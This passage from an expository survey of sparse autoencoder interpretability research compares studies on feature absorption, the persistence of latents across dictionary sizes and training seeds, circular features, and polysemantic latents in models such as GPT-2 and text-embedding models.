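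| Meta-latent | Strength |
|---|---|
| Science and scientists | 0.31 |
| Prominent figures | 0.30 |
| Space and astronomy | 0.25 |
| German names, places and words | 0.21 |
| Electricity and energy | 0.20 |
| Words starting with a capital E | 0.19 |

These entries sort people and words in several ways that cut across one another, including by profession, fame, nationality and spelling. Bussmann and colleagues explain this mixture the same way they explain absorption. A reference to Einstein always involves these properties, so the sparsest solution is for the Einstein latent to include their directions too, which means a single narrow latent can absorb features from several taxonomies.

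Splitting looks similar when latents are broken down into meta-latents. In the dictionary of 24,576, a latent for the word "talk" uses a single meta-latent, for talking and speaking. In the dictionary of 49,152, it splits into seven latents, most of which combine that meta-latent with others, such as "verbs used as nouns" for "talk" as a noun. For this case, Bussmann and colleagues used a different meta-SAE, trained on all eight dictionaries together. They suspect that its training favoured meta-latents for broad entries, since those appear in dictionaries of several sizes.

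To check whether the decompositions make sense, Leask and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the meta-latents active on one latent and asked it to choose that latent from five descriptions. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. This suggests the meta-latent descriptions are informative, but it doesn't establish that GPT-2 itself builds "Einstein" from these parts. Some decompositions are odd. The latent for the Android operating system, for example, breaks down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

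The meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the remaining 45% could include something specific to Einstein. Bussmann and colleagues don't claim to have found the "true" atoms, and say they wouldn't be surprised if meta-latents were about as atomic as the latents of an ordinary SAE of the same size. The two kinds of latents are similar enough that the meta-SAE did only slightly worse when each meta-latent's direction was replaced with the most similar one from an ordinary SAE and the encoder was retrained.

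The result is therefore good evidence that some of the larger dictionary's entries can be broken down further, but much weaker evidence about what the smallest parts would be. Leask and colleagues also chose the number of meta-latents, and a meta-SAE of another size might split the Einstein latent differently. They recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. On eight classification datasets, they found no consistent relation between a dictionary's size and the accuracy of its best single latent.

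### The recovery principle

In Peng and colleagues' more optimistic account, small dictionaries differ from large ones mainly because they are small. Their theorem on unique dictionaries, described in the previous section, covers only dictionaries that rebuild every activation exactly, but their "recovery principle" covers dictionaries that are too small to hold all the features and rebuild the activations only roughly.

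Rank the network's features from the most to the least common, and let $p_j$ be the share of inputs on which feature $j$ is active. A dictionary of size $m$ has room for the $m$ most common features. The combined frequency of all the others is

$$T(m) = \sum_{j>m} p_j$$

By the theorem, the dictionary recovers feature $i$ if $p_i \ge C\,T(m)$, where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on dictionary size or the total number of features. The rough reason is that the features left out can cause only a limited error. If a feature is much more common than all of them combined, any dictionary that represents it badly has a larger error than a good dictionary of the same size. As $m$ grows, $T(m)$ shrinks, so the list of recovered features gets longer without losing its earlier entries.

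The theorem assumes that the dictionary may use as many active latents as there are active features, that feature strengths vary, and that no feature always accompanies another. It also assumes that training brings the error within a constant factor of the best possible. If feature frequencies fall with the square of their rank, the number of features the theorem covers grows only with the square root of the dictionary size $m$, so going from 4,096 entries to 131,072 multiplies that number by less than 6. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees.

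Hierarchies violate the assumption that no feature always accompanies another, so Peng and colleagues prove a separate theorem for families of one parent feature and two children. If the family is common enough, a large enough dictionary has latents that fire on almost the same inputs as the parent and each child.

This result is compatible with the proof that absorption lowers the loss, because the two proofs make different assumptions. Under absorption, the broad latent has to fire at the parent's strength minus $\delta$ times the child's. Chanin and colleagues set both strengths to 1, so this value is never negative. Peng and colleagues allow a child to be stronger than its parent. If the parent has strength 0.5 and the child 1, the broad latent would need a negative value whenever $\delta$ is above 0.5, which SAEs don't allow. Their dictionaries also limit the number of active latents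 but don't penalize the latents' values, so using one latent instead of two has no benefit when the limit permits both.

If the principle holds, many latents in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. Dictionaries trained on different texts should share the features that occur often in both, and large enough dictionaries should contain broad features as well as narrow ones.

### Which latents persist?

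Peng and colleagues tested the predictions on two text-embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 entries on embeddings of about 90 million texts. The smallest dictionaries used 32 active latents per text, and the two largest used 128.

To test the first prediction, they paired the entries of each dictionary one to one with those of every larger dictionary, accepting a pair only if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7. They called an entry persistent if it had a partner in all of the larger dictionaries. They also retrained the smaller dictionary with 128 active latents, leaving the larger ones unchanged, and the right-hand columns below show the results.

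| Dictionary size | Larger dictionaries | Gemini | Nemotron | Gemini, 128 active | Nemotron, 128 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 43.2% | 41.0% |
| 4,096 | 5 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 58.7% | 63.6% |
| 32,768 | 2 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 39.3% | 41.5% |

About 70% of the entries in the dictionaries of 4,096 persist. This can't be due to chance, because two random directions in thousands of dimensions almost never have a similarity near 0.7.

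A threshold of 0.7 is still generous, because it accepts directions 45 degrees apart. Suppose a small dictionary has one "pet" latent, which points mostly along "pet" and slightly along each kind of pet, while a larger dictionary has only narrow latents such as "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog". If there are $n$ equally common kinds of pet, and the features are orthogonal and equally strong, the cosine similarity between the broad latent and each narrow one is $\sqrt{(n+1)/(2n)}$. This is above 0.707 for every $n$, so a latent can pass the test as persistent even though it has split.

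Comparing when the latents fire is a stricter test. In the same example, if pets are rare in the data, the correlation between the broad latent and a narrow one is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.58 for three kinds of pet. Peng and colleagues also made this comparison, again with a threshold of 0.7, and found that 59.7% of the Gemini latents and 66.4% of the Nemotron latents in the dictionaries of 4,096 persisted. These figures are better evidence than the headline one, and most latents still persisted by this measure.

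The frequencies of the latents support the same conclusion. The larger SAEs kept a similar number of common latents and added a long tail of rare ones. An SAE can do this because its categories may overlap, so a text about hash browns can activate both a broad "food" latent and a narrow one. K-means puts each text in exactly one cluster, so adding clusters makes them all smaller.

For the second prediction, Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 entries on five collections of text. Any two dictionaries for the same model shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. As a baseline, they used principal components, which are perpendicular directions chosen to capture the most variation in the data. Usually about 1% of those matched, and never more than 15%.

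Principal components are a weak baseline because a small change in the data can rotate two components that capture similar amounts of variation, as in the round cloud of activations that has no privileged axes. The five collections also overlap, and eight of the ten possible pairs share at least one source dataset. But the principal components were computed from the same overlapping collections and matched far less often, so the SAEs do seem to find directions that depend less on the choice of texts.

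### The broad feature that came back

The third prediction is the most relevant to absorption. Peng and colleagues used three hierarchies with known answers: the first letter and first two letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological classification of species. For each category, they found the single latent that identified it best and tested that latent on held-out examples. On average, the dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 entries did best at every level, including the broadest.

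Words that start with "a" show how a broad feature can disappear and return. For each two-letter beginning, the table gives the share of words on which the best "a" latent in the Gemini dictionaries fired.

| Dictionary size | Active latents | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

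The middle row shows the same failure that Chanin and colleagues found with "short". The dictionary with 2,048 latents has separate ones for "ab", "ap" and "as", and each of their directions contains some of the "a" direction. In the largest dictionary, the "a" latent again covers nearly everything.

Peng and colleagues attribute this to the number of latents available for a family of features, such as "pet", "cat" and "dog". With one latent, the best choice is a blend that fires on every pet. With two, the best choice is "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", and no latent fires on all pets. With three, the dictionary can have a latent for each feature, provided enough latents can be active at once, since a cat now activates both "pet" and "cat" instead of only "pet plus cat".

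Dictionary size and the number of active latents both change in the table, because the largest dictionary also has four times as many active latents. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries 128 active latents too, the dip disappeared. They suggest that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents. If so, a broad feature's return at large sizes is weaker evidence for the effect of size than it first appears, since the smaller dictionaries also had the feature when they were given enough active latents.

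### Comparing the two studies

The studies by Leask and Peng reach opposite conclusions about dictionary size, but they differ in almost every part of the set-up.

| | Leask and colleagues | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B | Two text-embedding models |
| One activation covers | A token in its context | A whole text |
| Dictionary sizes | 768 to 98,304 (GPT-2); 16,384 and 32,768 (Gemma) | 512 to 131,072 |
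| Active latents per input | 35 to 44 on average | 32, rising to 128 |
| Similarity threshold | 0.7 (GPT-2), 0.4 (Gemma) | 0.7 |
| Main comparison | Whether the larger dictionary has entries unlike any in the smaller | Whether the smaller dictionary's entries recur in all larger ones |

Much of the evidence is compatible, because a larger dictionary can have many novel latents and still keep most of the old ones, as the recovery principle predicts. The studies also interpret a similarity of 0.7 differently. Leask and colleagues take it as a sign that two latents carry similar information, possibly after a split, whereas Peng and colleagues count it as the same direction surviving.

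They disagree about the combined latents. The GPT-2 dictionaries grew 128-fold while the number of active latents stayed almost constant. According to Peng and colleagues, an SAE learns "Einstein" as a bundle of properties under exactly this condition. This explanation is plausible but untested on GPT-2. The 128 active latents in the embedding study describe a whole text, which may mention many subjects, so it is unclear how many are needed to describe a single token.

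Raising the number of active latents can also cause errors. In *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on simulated data with an average of 11 active features. An SAE with 11 active latents learned the true features exactly. With 5, every latent was wrong to some degree, because the SAE mixed features that tend to occur together. With 18, many latents were still correct, but others were mixtures. Nobody knows the right number for a real model, and the evidence from the embedding models is mixed. Giving the small dictionaries 128 active latents removed the dip for "a" but lowered the share of persistent entries in the 4,096-entry Gemini dictionary from 72.6% to 58.7%.

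Roughly 30% of entries don't persist even in the more favourable case. Some of this loss would occur even between dictionaries of the same size, because separate training runs differ. Rarity accounts for more of it. In dictionaries of 16,384 to 65,536 entries, a randomly chosen persistent entry was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80% to 92% of the time. The recovery principle predicts this pattern, though the link between rarity and loss was weaker in the smallest dictionaries.

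When Peng and colleagues simulated data with true features and no hierarchy, and used the right number of active latents, between 94% and 96% of latents persisted, judged by when they fired and with a stricter threshold of 0.8. Only 60% to 66% persisted in the embedding models. This lower figure may be because the SAEs had the wrong number of active latents, because real features are harder to learn than simulated ones, or because part of what the embeddings contain doesn't consist of atomic features. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

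Persistence also can't show that an entry is atomic, since a common enough combination could appear in dictionaries of every size. Peng and colleagues do decompose entries of smaller dictionaries, such as one related to the word "transform", into directions from the largest, which has 131,072 entries. But they use the largest dictionary's entries as stand-ins for atoms and acknowledge that there is no guarantee they are atomic. Training a meta-SAE on that dictionary would test whether its entries decompose as "Einstein" did, but neither study reports doing so.

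## Do separate training runs find the same features?

Even at a fixed size, a dictionary depends partly on chance. An SAE starts training from random values, which are set by a number called the seed. If the activations fully determined the dictionary, a new seed would change only the order of its entries.

To test this, researchers train two SAEs on the same activations with different seeds. They then use the Hungarian algorithm to pair the latents one to one so that the average cosine similarity is as high as possible. Peng and colleagues paired latents in a similar way across dictionary sizes, and researchers comparing seeds usually apply the same threshold of 0.7.

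### Shared and orphan latents

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran this test on several language models. They counted a latent as shared only if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same latent in the other dictionary, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them, while two of about 33,000 for the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42%. Average similarity between matched latents can also be low; *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks that solve physics equations, reports about 0.35.

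Paulo and Belrose call the unmatched latents orphans. Orphans were harder to explain on average, but many had a clear meaning. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The latent it was paired with in the other run has a similarity of only 0.10 to it and fires on fragments inside longer words.

An orphan, a latent found in only one run, doesn't contradict the other run's dictionary, which may lack it. Each run may find part of one long list of features. If so, more runs should gradually complete the list, but with nine runs, about 35% of a typical run's latents still appeared in no other run. The overlap also fell as dictionaries grew. Rare latents may account for some of that drop, because frequently active latents were more often shared, though some orphans were also frequently active.

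Agreement between runs also depends on the type of SAE. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. Earlier studies of GPT-2 that used smaller ReLU dictionaries had found more than 90% agreement. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) notes that a 2025 study by Song and colleagues found the opposite, with TopK SAEs agreeing more. Differences in how many latents never fire may explain part of the conflict.

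Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" and not a complete list of what the model uses. They attribute the disagreement between runs to the SAE's loss, which has many local optima where training can settle. The disagreement is good evidence that a single run doesn't recover a canonical set, but weaker evidence that no such set exists. In a simulation by Wang and colleagues, two ordinary SAEs had an average similarity of only 0.57 even though a correct dictionary existed.

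### How often one latent reappears

With many runs, researchers can measure each latent's stability separately. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For every latent in one run, they computed the share of the other 95 runs that contained a latent with a similar decoder direction, again using a threshold of 0.7.

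On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the runs, but few latents were near that average. About half reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, which Gerasimov and colleagues call stable. Another 8% to 10%, which they call unstable, reappeared in at most 5% of the runs. The unstable share fell at first with longer training, then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

This is a much higher rate of agreement than Paulo and Belrose found. The studies used different models and dictionary sizes, and only Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder directions to match. One-to-one matching doesn't explain the gap, because Gerasimov and colleagues got nearly the same results when they used it.

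Gerasimov and colleagues measured what stable and unstable latents contribute by setting some of each to zero and checking how much worse the reconstruction became. They removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones because unstable latents fire less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%. Removing the unstable latents barely changed the reconstruction, and GPT-2's next-token predictions got only modestly worse when the researchers put that reconstruction back into the model. Removing the smaller number of stable latents did much more damage.

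The groups also differ in content. A language model wrote explanations of the latents, and the word "substring" appeared in 39% of those for unstable latents but 11% of those for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% of the explanations for unstable latents and 32% of those for stable ones. A typical unstable latent fires on words that start with "Tor", while a typical stable one fires on "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose.

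Seed dependence is therefore a smaller problem for explaining a model's usual behaviour than the number of orphan latents suggests. It is still a serious problem for anyone who wants a complete list of features, because an average over ordinary text barely reflects a latent that matters on one prompt in a million.

Gerasimov and colleagues also compared types of SAE on the same GPT-2 activations, including JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate firing threshold for each latent.

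| SAE type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The ReLU SAE is the most repeatable but the least accurate. The trade-off isn't fixed, though, because the JumpReLU SAE matches the accuracy of the largest TopK setting with about a third as many unstable latents.

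### The same plane with different axes

Two runs can learn different directions that span the same space. In the round cloud of activations from the first section, one run might learn two perpendicular axes and another the same axes turned by about 37 degrees. An activation with coordinates 3 and 4 on the first run's axes would then have coordinates 4.8 and 1.4 on the second run's. Both descriptions are exact, but the larger coordinate is on the second axis in the first run and on the first axis in the second run.

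The usual test would miss this disagreement. Each axis has a similarity of 0.8 to its counterpart, so both pairs count as shared. If a dictionary has a latent for each end of each axis, no rotation within the plane can take a latent more than 45 degrees from its nearest counterpart, so the similarity never falls below 0.71. Rotations are easier to detect in larger subspaces. A direction midway between $n$ perpendicular axes has a similarity of $1/\sqrt{n}$ to each, or 0.58 for three axes and 0.32 for ten.

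Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of such a shared subspace in GPT-2. The subspace that best fitted the unstable latents of one run fitted those of other runs almost as well. By their measure, the unstable latents spread over roughly 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for equally large sets of stable latents. Any two subspaces that large would overlap considerably by chance, so the evidence is how close the fit is.

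They then built a simulation with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in generic directions, while the other 20 lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features at equal strength. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. The latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched the true directions poorly, but the subspaces they spanned were more alike across runs than expected by chance.

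The runs recovered even the plane only roughly. If each run had scattered 20 latents at random over it, almost every latent would have had a counterpart within 45 degrees and so counted as reappearing. Still, the simulation shows that runs can agree on a region but disagree about its contents, even when the contents are definite. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

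### Circles and curves

A flat subspace is the simplest case, and the weekday circle that Smith cited is a more complex one. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found it in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B and described it in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). They call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. Their interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that the models use the circles to work out, for example, which day comes two days after Monday.

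An SAE could represent the circle with the axes of its plane, but most points would then need two active latents. The sparsity penalty discourages this, so the SAE tends to learn many latents that each cover a short arc. Nelson and colleagues describe the general case as covering a curved surface with flat patches.

The patches can start anywhere if the points fill the circle evenly. With seven evenly spaced latents and one active at a time, the reconstruction misses on average about 6% of the points' squared distance from the circle's centre. With 14 latents it misses about 1.7%. Rotating all the latents together doesn't change these averages, so the data don't push two runs toward the same starting point.

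In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) offer this as one explanation of seed dependence. They trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and found that the SAEs spread each curve over many overlapping latents instead of using a small group that spans it. For calendar years, most SAEs learned some latents for the last digit, which fire on every tenth year, and others that carry information about the decade. These categories cut across each other, since 1987 shares its last digit with 1947 and its decade with 1983.

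The days of the week are a poor example of a continuous curve. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved an activation around the circle of days at an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The model's output hardly changed near each day, then changed quickly between days. The gaps don't seem to represent times of day either. Moving halfway to the next day shifted the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move along a separate "early to late" direction shifted it by one to two hours. In web text, the activations formed seven clusters once the researchers removed the shift caused by the preceding words.

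With seven clusters, one set of patches fits better than others. If the days were seven evenly spaced points, seven latents aimed at them would reconstruct them exactly, while the same latents rotated by half the spacing between days would lose 19% of the squared length. We would then expect separate runs to find the same features for the days. Gupta and colleagues note that weekdays are a discrete concept and leave continuous ones, such as colour, for future work. The argument that the choice of patches is arbitrary may still hold for continuous concepts.

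### Training for agreement

To make runs agree more, Nelson and colleagues added three changes to a TopK SAE, one at a time. They allowed latents to take negative values, penalised similar directions among latents likely to be active together, and gave the encoder several steps to refine its output. They measured agreement by the average similarity of matched directions and by the share of the latents active in either run that were active in both.

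| SAE | Directions, simulated | Active latents, simulated | Directions, Pythia 160M | Active latents, Pythia 160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Negative values allowed | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Penalty added | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Multi-step encoder added | >0.99 | >0.99 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

The full version is almost perfectly repeatable on simulated data with randomly chosen directions. On Pythia 160M it rebuilds activations more accurately than the others but agrees least across runs. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck before it reaches the best solution. Another possibility is that real activations, unlike the simulated ones, aren't sparse sums of a fixed list of directions.

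Wang and colleagues' Ordered SAE, which puts common features first, also had mixed results on a real model, Gemma 2 2B. They compared it with Matryoshka SAEs, which impose a looser order by groups. The Ordered SAE's early entries agreed more across seeds than those of the Matryoshka SAEs, but its later entries and its dictionary as a whole agreed less. Wang and colleagues warn that imposing the wrong order could suppress other, equally valid sets of directions.

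A simpler method keeps the encoder and decoder aligned. *Aligned Training* (2026), also by Brzozowski and Chung, reports that this raises agreement for both ReLU and TopK SAEs.

### Repeatable or right?

Separate training runs can agree because they start from the same dictionary. Archetypal SAEs, which Fel and colleagues proposed in 2025, build each direction as a weighted average of representative data points. They appeared unusually stable across runs, but Brzozowski and Chung found that every run began with an identical dictionary. When they gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same fixed start, its runs agreed even more closely than the archetypal ones.

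Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, where runs agree at the end, from stabilisation, where they start apart and converge. Only stabilisation is evidence that the data constrain the result. On Pythia 160M, the distance between two ordinary TopK runs with random starts fell to about 0.17 over 50 million tokens. The distance between archetypal runs with random starts fell from about 0.88 to only 0.35. So the ordinary SAEs converged considerably, and the archetypal constraint slowed convergence.

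When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents collapsed, although automatic explanations of the latents could still score well. This suggests that the stable latents of the trained model depend on something GPT-2 learned and aren't just an artifact of the SAE.

Selecting latents that recur across runs can also work to some extent. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After brief training, the dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and was more stable. But the training also moved some latents towards less repeatable directions, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction and that a dictionary of only stable latents would leave something out.

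Separate runs can also make the same mistakes. In Wang and colleagues' simulation, ordinary SAEs were closer to one another (0.57) than to the true dictionary (0.48), so they probably shared some errors. Ordered SAEs were closer to the true dictionary (0.81) than to one another (0.66). Without the true dictionary, a researcher could have measured only the agreement between runs (0.57 and 0.66), and could not have told from it how much closer the Ordered SAEs came to the truth.

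## Does a feature that responds to unrelated things mix several concepts?

A latent can appear in every training run and still fire on things that seem unrelated. Whether they are related depends on the categories the observer uses. Suppose a neuron responds to onions, garlic and lilies. A cook would probably call it polysemantic, but a botanist might label it "traditional lily family".

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines polysemantic neurons more strictly than most by adding a causal requirement. Two distinct concepts must each strongly activate the neuron, and intervening on those activations must affect the model's behaviour on both. The definition doesn't specify when two concepts count as distinct.

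### Three explanations

Superposition is the usual explanation for a unit that responds to unrelated things. A unit that detects one feature also responds to others whose directions overlap with that feature's. If a latent lines up well with one feature, its responses to other features should mostly be weak.

The dictionary could also be at fault. If an SAE has too few latents, or can use too few at once, it may merge features that tend to occur together into one latent. That latent then fires strongly on all of them, and a larger dictionary should separate them.

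The unit may instead follow a single rule that the observer's categories cut across, as the cook's categories cut across the lily family. In that case there is nothing to separate, although a larger dictionary may split the latent anyway.

### The "transform" latent

One latent in Peng and colleagues' study of text-embedding models fits more than one of these explanations. The latent, from their Gemini dictionary of 4,096 entries, fires on a list of mathematical transforms, a description of an electrical transformer, and "are autobots stronger than decepticons?", a question about the robots in the Transformers films. It mixes unrelated subjects, but the names of those subjects are nearly the same word.

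Peng and colleagues read it as a mixture. They call such a latent a "molecule", a learned direction that combines several atomic ones because the features often occur together and a shared entry saves space. To find the ingredients, they rebuilt its direction from the 131,072 entries of their largest dictionary, adding one entry at a time until the squared error fell below 0.05. This took 17 entries. The five with the largest positive weights were:

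| Latent in the largest dictionary | Weight | A text that activates it |
|---|---|---|
| The word "transform" | 0.68 | "what is oncogenic transformation" |
| The Transformers franchise | 0.20 | "Transformers: Prime" |
| Change | 0.17 | "how do i change my azure subscription?" |
| Electrical transformers | 0.16 | "how does transformer work" |
| Combined rotations and reflections | 0.06 | Instructions for rotating a vector around a point |

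The fit is close, with a cosine similarity of 0.975. The seventeen entries account for 95% of the squared length, while seventeen picked the same way from 131,072 random directions would account for only about a tenth. The larger dictionary's latents are also more selective. The question about autobots activates the franchise latent but not the "transform" latent, and a question about the steel in transformer cores mainly activates the electrical one.

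If the molecular model is right, latents that share an ingredient should also have similar directions, and the similarity should fade once the ingredient has its own latent. Peng and colleagues checked this on latents for words beginning with "a". The median similarity between them fell from 0.14 in the dictionary of 32,768 entries to 0.01 in the largest, which also had twice as many active latents.

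But the latent with the largest weight in the "transform" molecule (0.68) fires on political transformation, cancer biology, group theory and the boundaries of tectonic plates. It is at least as mixed by subject as the latent it helps to explain, and it is still present in the largest dictionary. Peng and colleagues describe the larger dictionary's latents as comparatively monosemantic, but that is true of this one only if we sort texts by wording rather than by subject.

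The small dictionary's latent may follow the word "transform" loosely, firing on texts about things that go by that name. It doesn't require the string itself, since it also fires on the autobots question, the question about steel cores, a summary of Kafka's *The Metamorphosis* and "what is ctrl t in photoshop?", none of which contains it. Ctrl+T is Photoshop's shortcut for Free Transform, and Kafka's German title, *Die Verwandlung*, can also mean "the transformation".

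The two readings make different predictions about untested texts. If the latent mixes subjects, it should fire on close relatives of each one, such as circuit breakers or other toy robots. If it follows the name, it should not fire on those, but should fire on "transform" in subjects outside the mix, such as business advice. The published examples can't show which reading is right, because Peng and colleagues chose them by hand to illustrate the range.

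One of their observations is evidence against assuming that the smaller dictionary's latent detects each of its ingredients. Many texts that activate the "change" latent don't activate this one, even though "change" is part of its direction.

The large dictionary doesn't follow a single taxonomy either. Its "change" latent fires on words for change in Dutch, Arabic and Spanish, so it responds to a meaning across different spellings. Its Transformers franchise latent fires weakly on the Korean name of the Asus Eee Pad Transformer, a tablet computer that shares only a name with the films.

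### Words with several meanings

Spelling and meaning cut across each other in ordinary vocabulary too. The "bank" that lends money shares its spelling with the "bank" of a river and its meaning with "lender". In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) tested how much apparent polysemanticity comes from word form. They took 407 nouns and verbs from a corpus where people had labelled each word's sense, and built pairs of sentences whose target words shared a form, a meaning, both or neither.

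In all nine language models tested, which had 110 million to 70 billion parameters, neuron activations were more similar for the same word with different meanings than for different words with the same meaning. In Llama 2 70B, the average cosine similarities were 0.117 and 0.076, respectively. To compare layers, this gap was expressed as a share of the full range, from pairs with neither word nor meaning in common to pairs with both. In GPT-2, the share fell from 74% in the first layer to 29% in the last. Much of the effect probably comes straight from the input, since the share is already 71% for GPT-2's token embeddings, before any layer has processed them.

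A neuron that fires on both lenders and rivers may just be responding to the word "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa's correction for this reclassifies only 6.5% of the neurons flagged as polysemantic in one middle layer of GPT-2, and about 10% averaged over all layers. They consider this a lower bound.

SAEs showed the same pattern. Of the latents active on an ambiguous word in GPT-2, between 18% and 32%, depending on the layer, responded about equally to both senses. If a small dictionary had merged the senses, quadrupling its size should have helped, but it made little difference:

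| GPT-2 layer | Blind to sense, about 32,000 latents | Blind to sense, about 128,000 latents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.7% | 32.6% |
| 5 | 24.1% | 25.7% |
| 8 | 17.7% | 22.4% |
| 11 | 28.9% | 25.9% |

This is decent evidence against the small-dictionary explanation for these latents, but it doesn't show that they track word forms. Latent 5132 in the smaller dictionary doesn't distinguish between the senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "kick". Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that it encodes lexical form. But those words don't share a form, and the latent fires on 47.5% of all inputs, so it may track something unrelated to the target word.

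Their evidence about neurons is better. Without using the sense labels, they selected neurons that respond reliably and specifically to one word. They found that 67% of these responded to the word regardless of its sense, and only 0.1% responded clearly more to one sense.

Dictionary size does matter when dictionaries are small. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta et al., 2025) tested SAEs for GPT-2 on 1,112 pairs of sentences. An SAE passed a pair if its most active latent on the target word was the same when the word had the same meaning in both sentences, and different when the meaning differed. Accuracy rose with dictionary size and levelled off at around 49,000 latents, which is compatible with the flat results above.

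Their test relies on its own division of words into meanings. It counts an open "space" in the jungle and the "space" between someone's teeth as one meaning. An SAE with one latent for landscapes and another for bodies could separate these uses, and the test would count that as an error. The layer also matters, because a latent might fail to distinguish a word's senses only because the network hasn't yet resolved the ambiguity at that layer. Earlier work reviewed in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) found that the depth at which networks separate a word's senses most clearly depends on the model family.

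### Labels written by language models

Nobody can read the examples for 100,000 latents, so researchers usually have a language model label the latents. The model receives the texts that most activate a latent and writes a short description. The same model or a second one then uses the description to predict the latent's activations on other texts.

Asking for one description of a unit assumes that its examples belong to one category. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) criticises this assumption and offers several descriptions per unit. But the descriptions still depend on how the examples are sorted. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes one method that takes examples from the top 1% of activations, sorts them into five clusters with a text-embedding model, and writes a description for each cluster. If the embedding groups texts by subject, the "transform" latent will get separate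 descriptions for mathematics, engineering and films, even if it responds only to the name.

The choice of examples also affects the label. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, report that an earlier labelling project got overly narrow descriptions from the strongest examples and overly broad ones from uniform sampling. Sampling evenly from every band of activation strength worked better. Labels can also be wrong. The automatic label for latent 5132 is "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale", which can hardly describe a latent that fires on nearly half of all inputs.

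Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested latents without labels in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They showed a language model 15 texts that activate a latent, asked it for ten new texts of the same kind, and counted how many of these also activated the latent. When they added an automatically generated description of the latent to the request, the new texts were less likely to activate it, apparently because the descriptions were often too general.

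### Atomic interpretable units

Zhang and Wang mainly propose a standard for a good dictionary. An atomic interpretable unit is something that gets credit directly in an explanation, without being broken down further. Ideally, each unit stands for one concept, each concept has one unit, the units cover every concept, none goes unused, and only a few are active at a time. The concepts have to be fixed at a stated level of detail, so whether a unit is atomic depends on the explanation somebody wants. Leask and colleagues required their canonical units to be atomic regardless of the explanation wanted.

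Zhang and Wang tested whether each latent stands for one concept by having a language model label it in at most 15 words, based on the 20 examples that activated it most strongly. The model then had to use the label to rank three other texts by how strongly they activated the latent, with one text each from the high, middle and low parts of its activation range. Random guessing would get the order right about 17% of the time. The researchers also measured each latent's dominance, its average share of the total activation on an input.

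Across more than 600 SAEs, the model ranked the texts correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. Zhang and Wang interpret the lower score as a sign of hidden polysemanticity in the latents that matter most. The gap is small and varies by type of SAE, from nearly 6 percentage points for one type to none for two others.

A latent could also score low because it follows a single rule that is hard to state in 15 words. Zhang and Wang tried longer labels on 28 SAEs and the gap remained, but they acknowledge that the ranking test doesn't count how many concepts a latent has. Their simulation is more direct evidence of mixing, because they knew the 128 concepts in the data. In 71 of 105 simulated SAEs, the dominant latents were significantly less tied to a single concept than the others.

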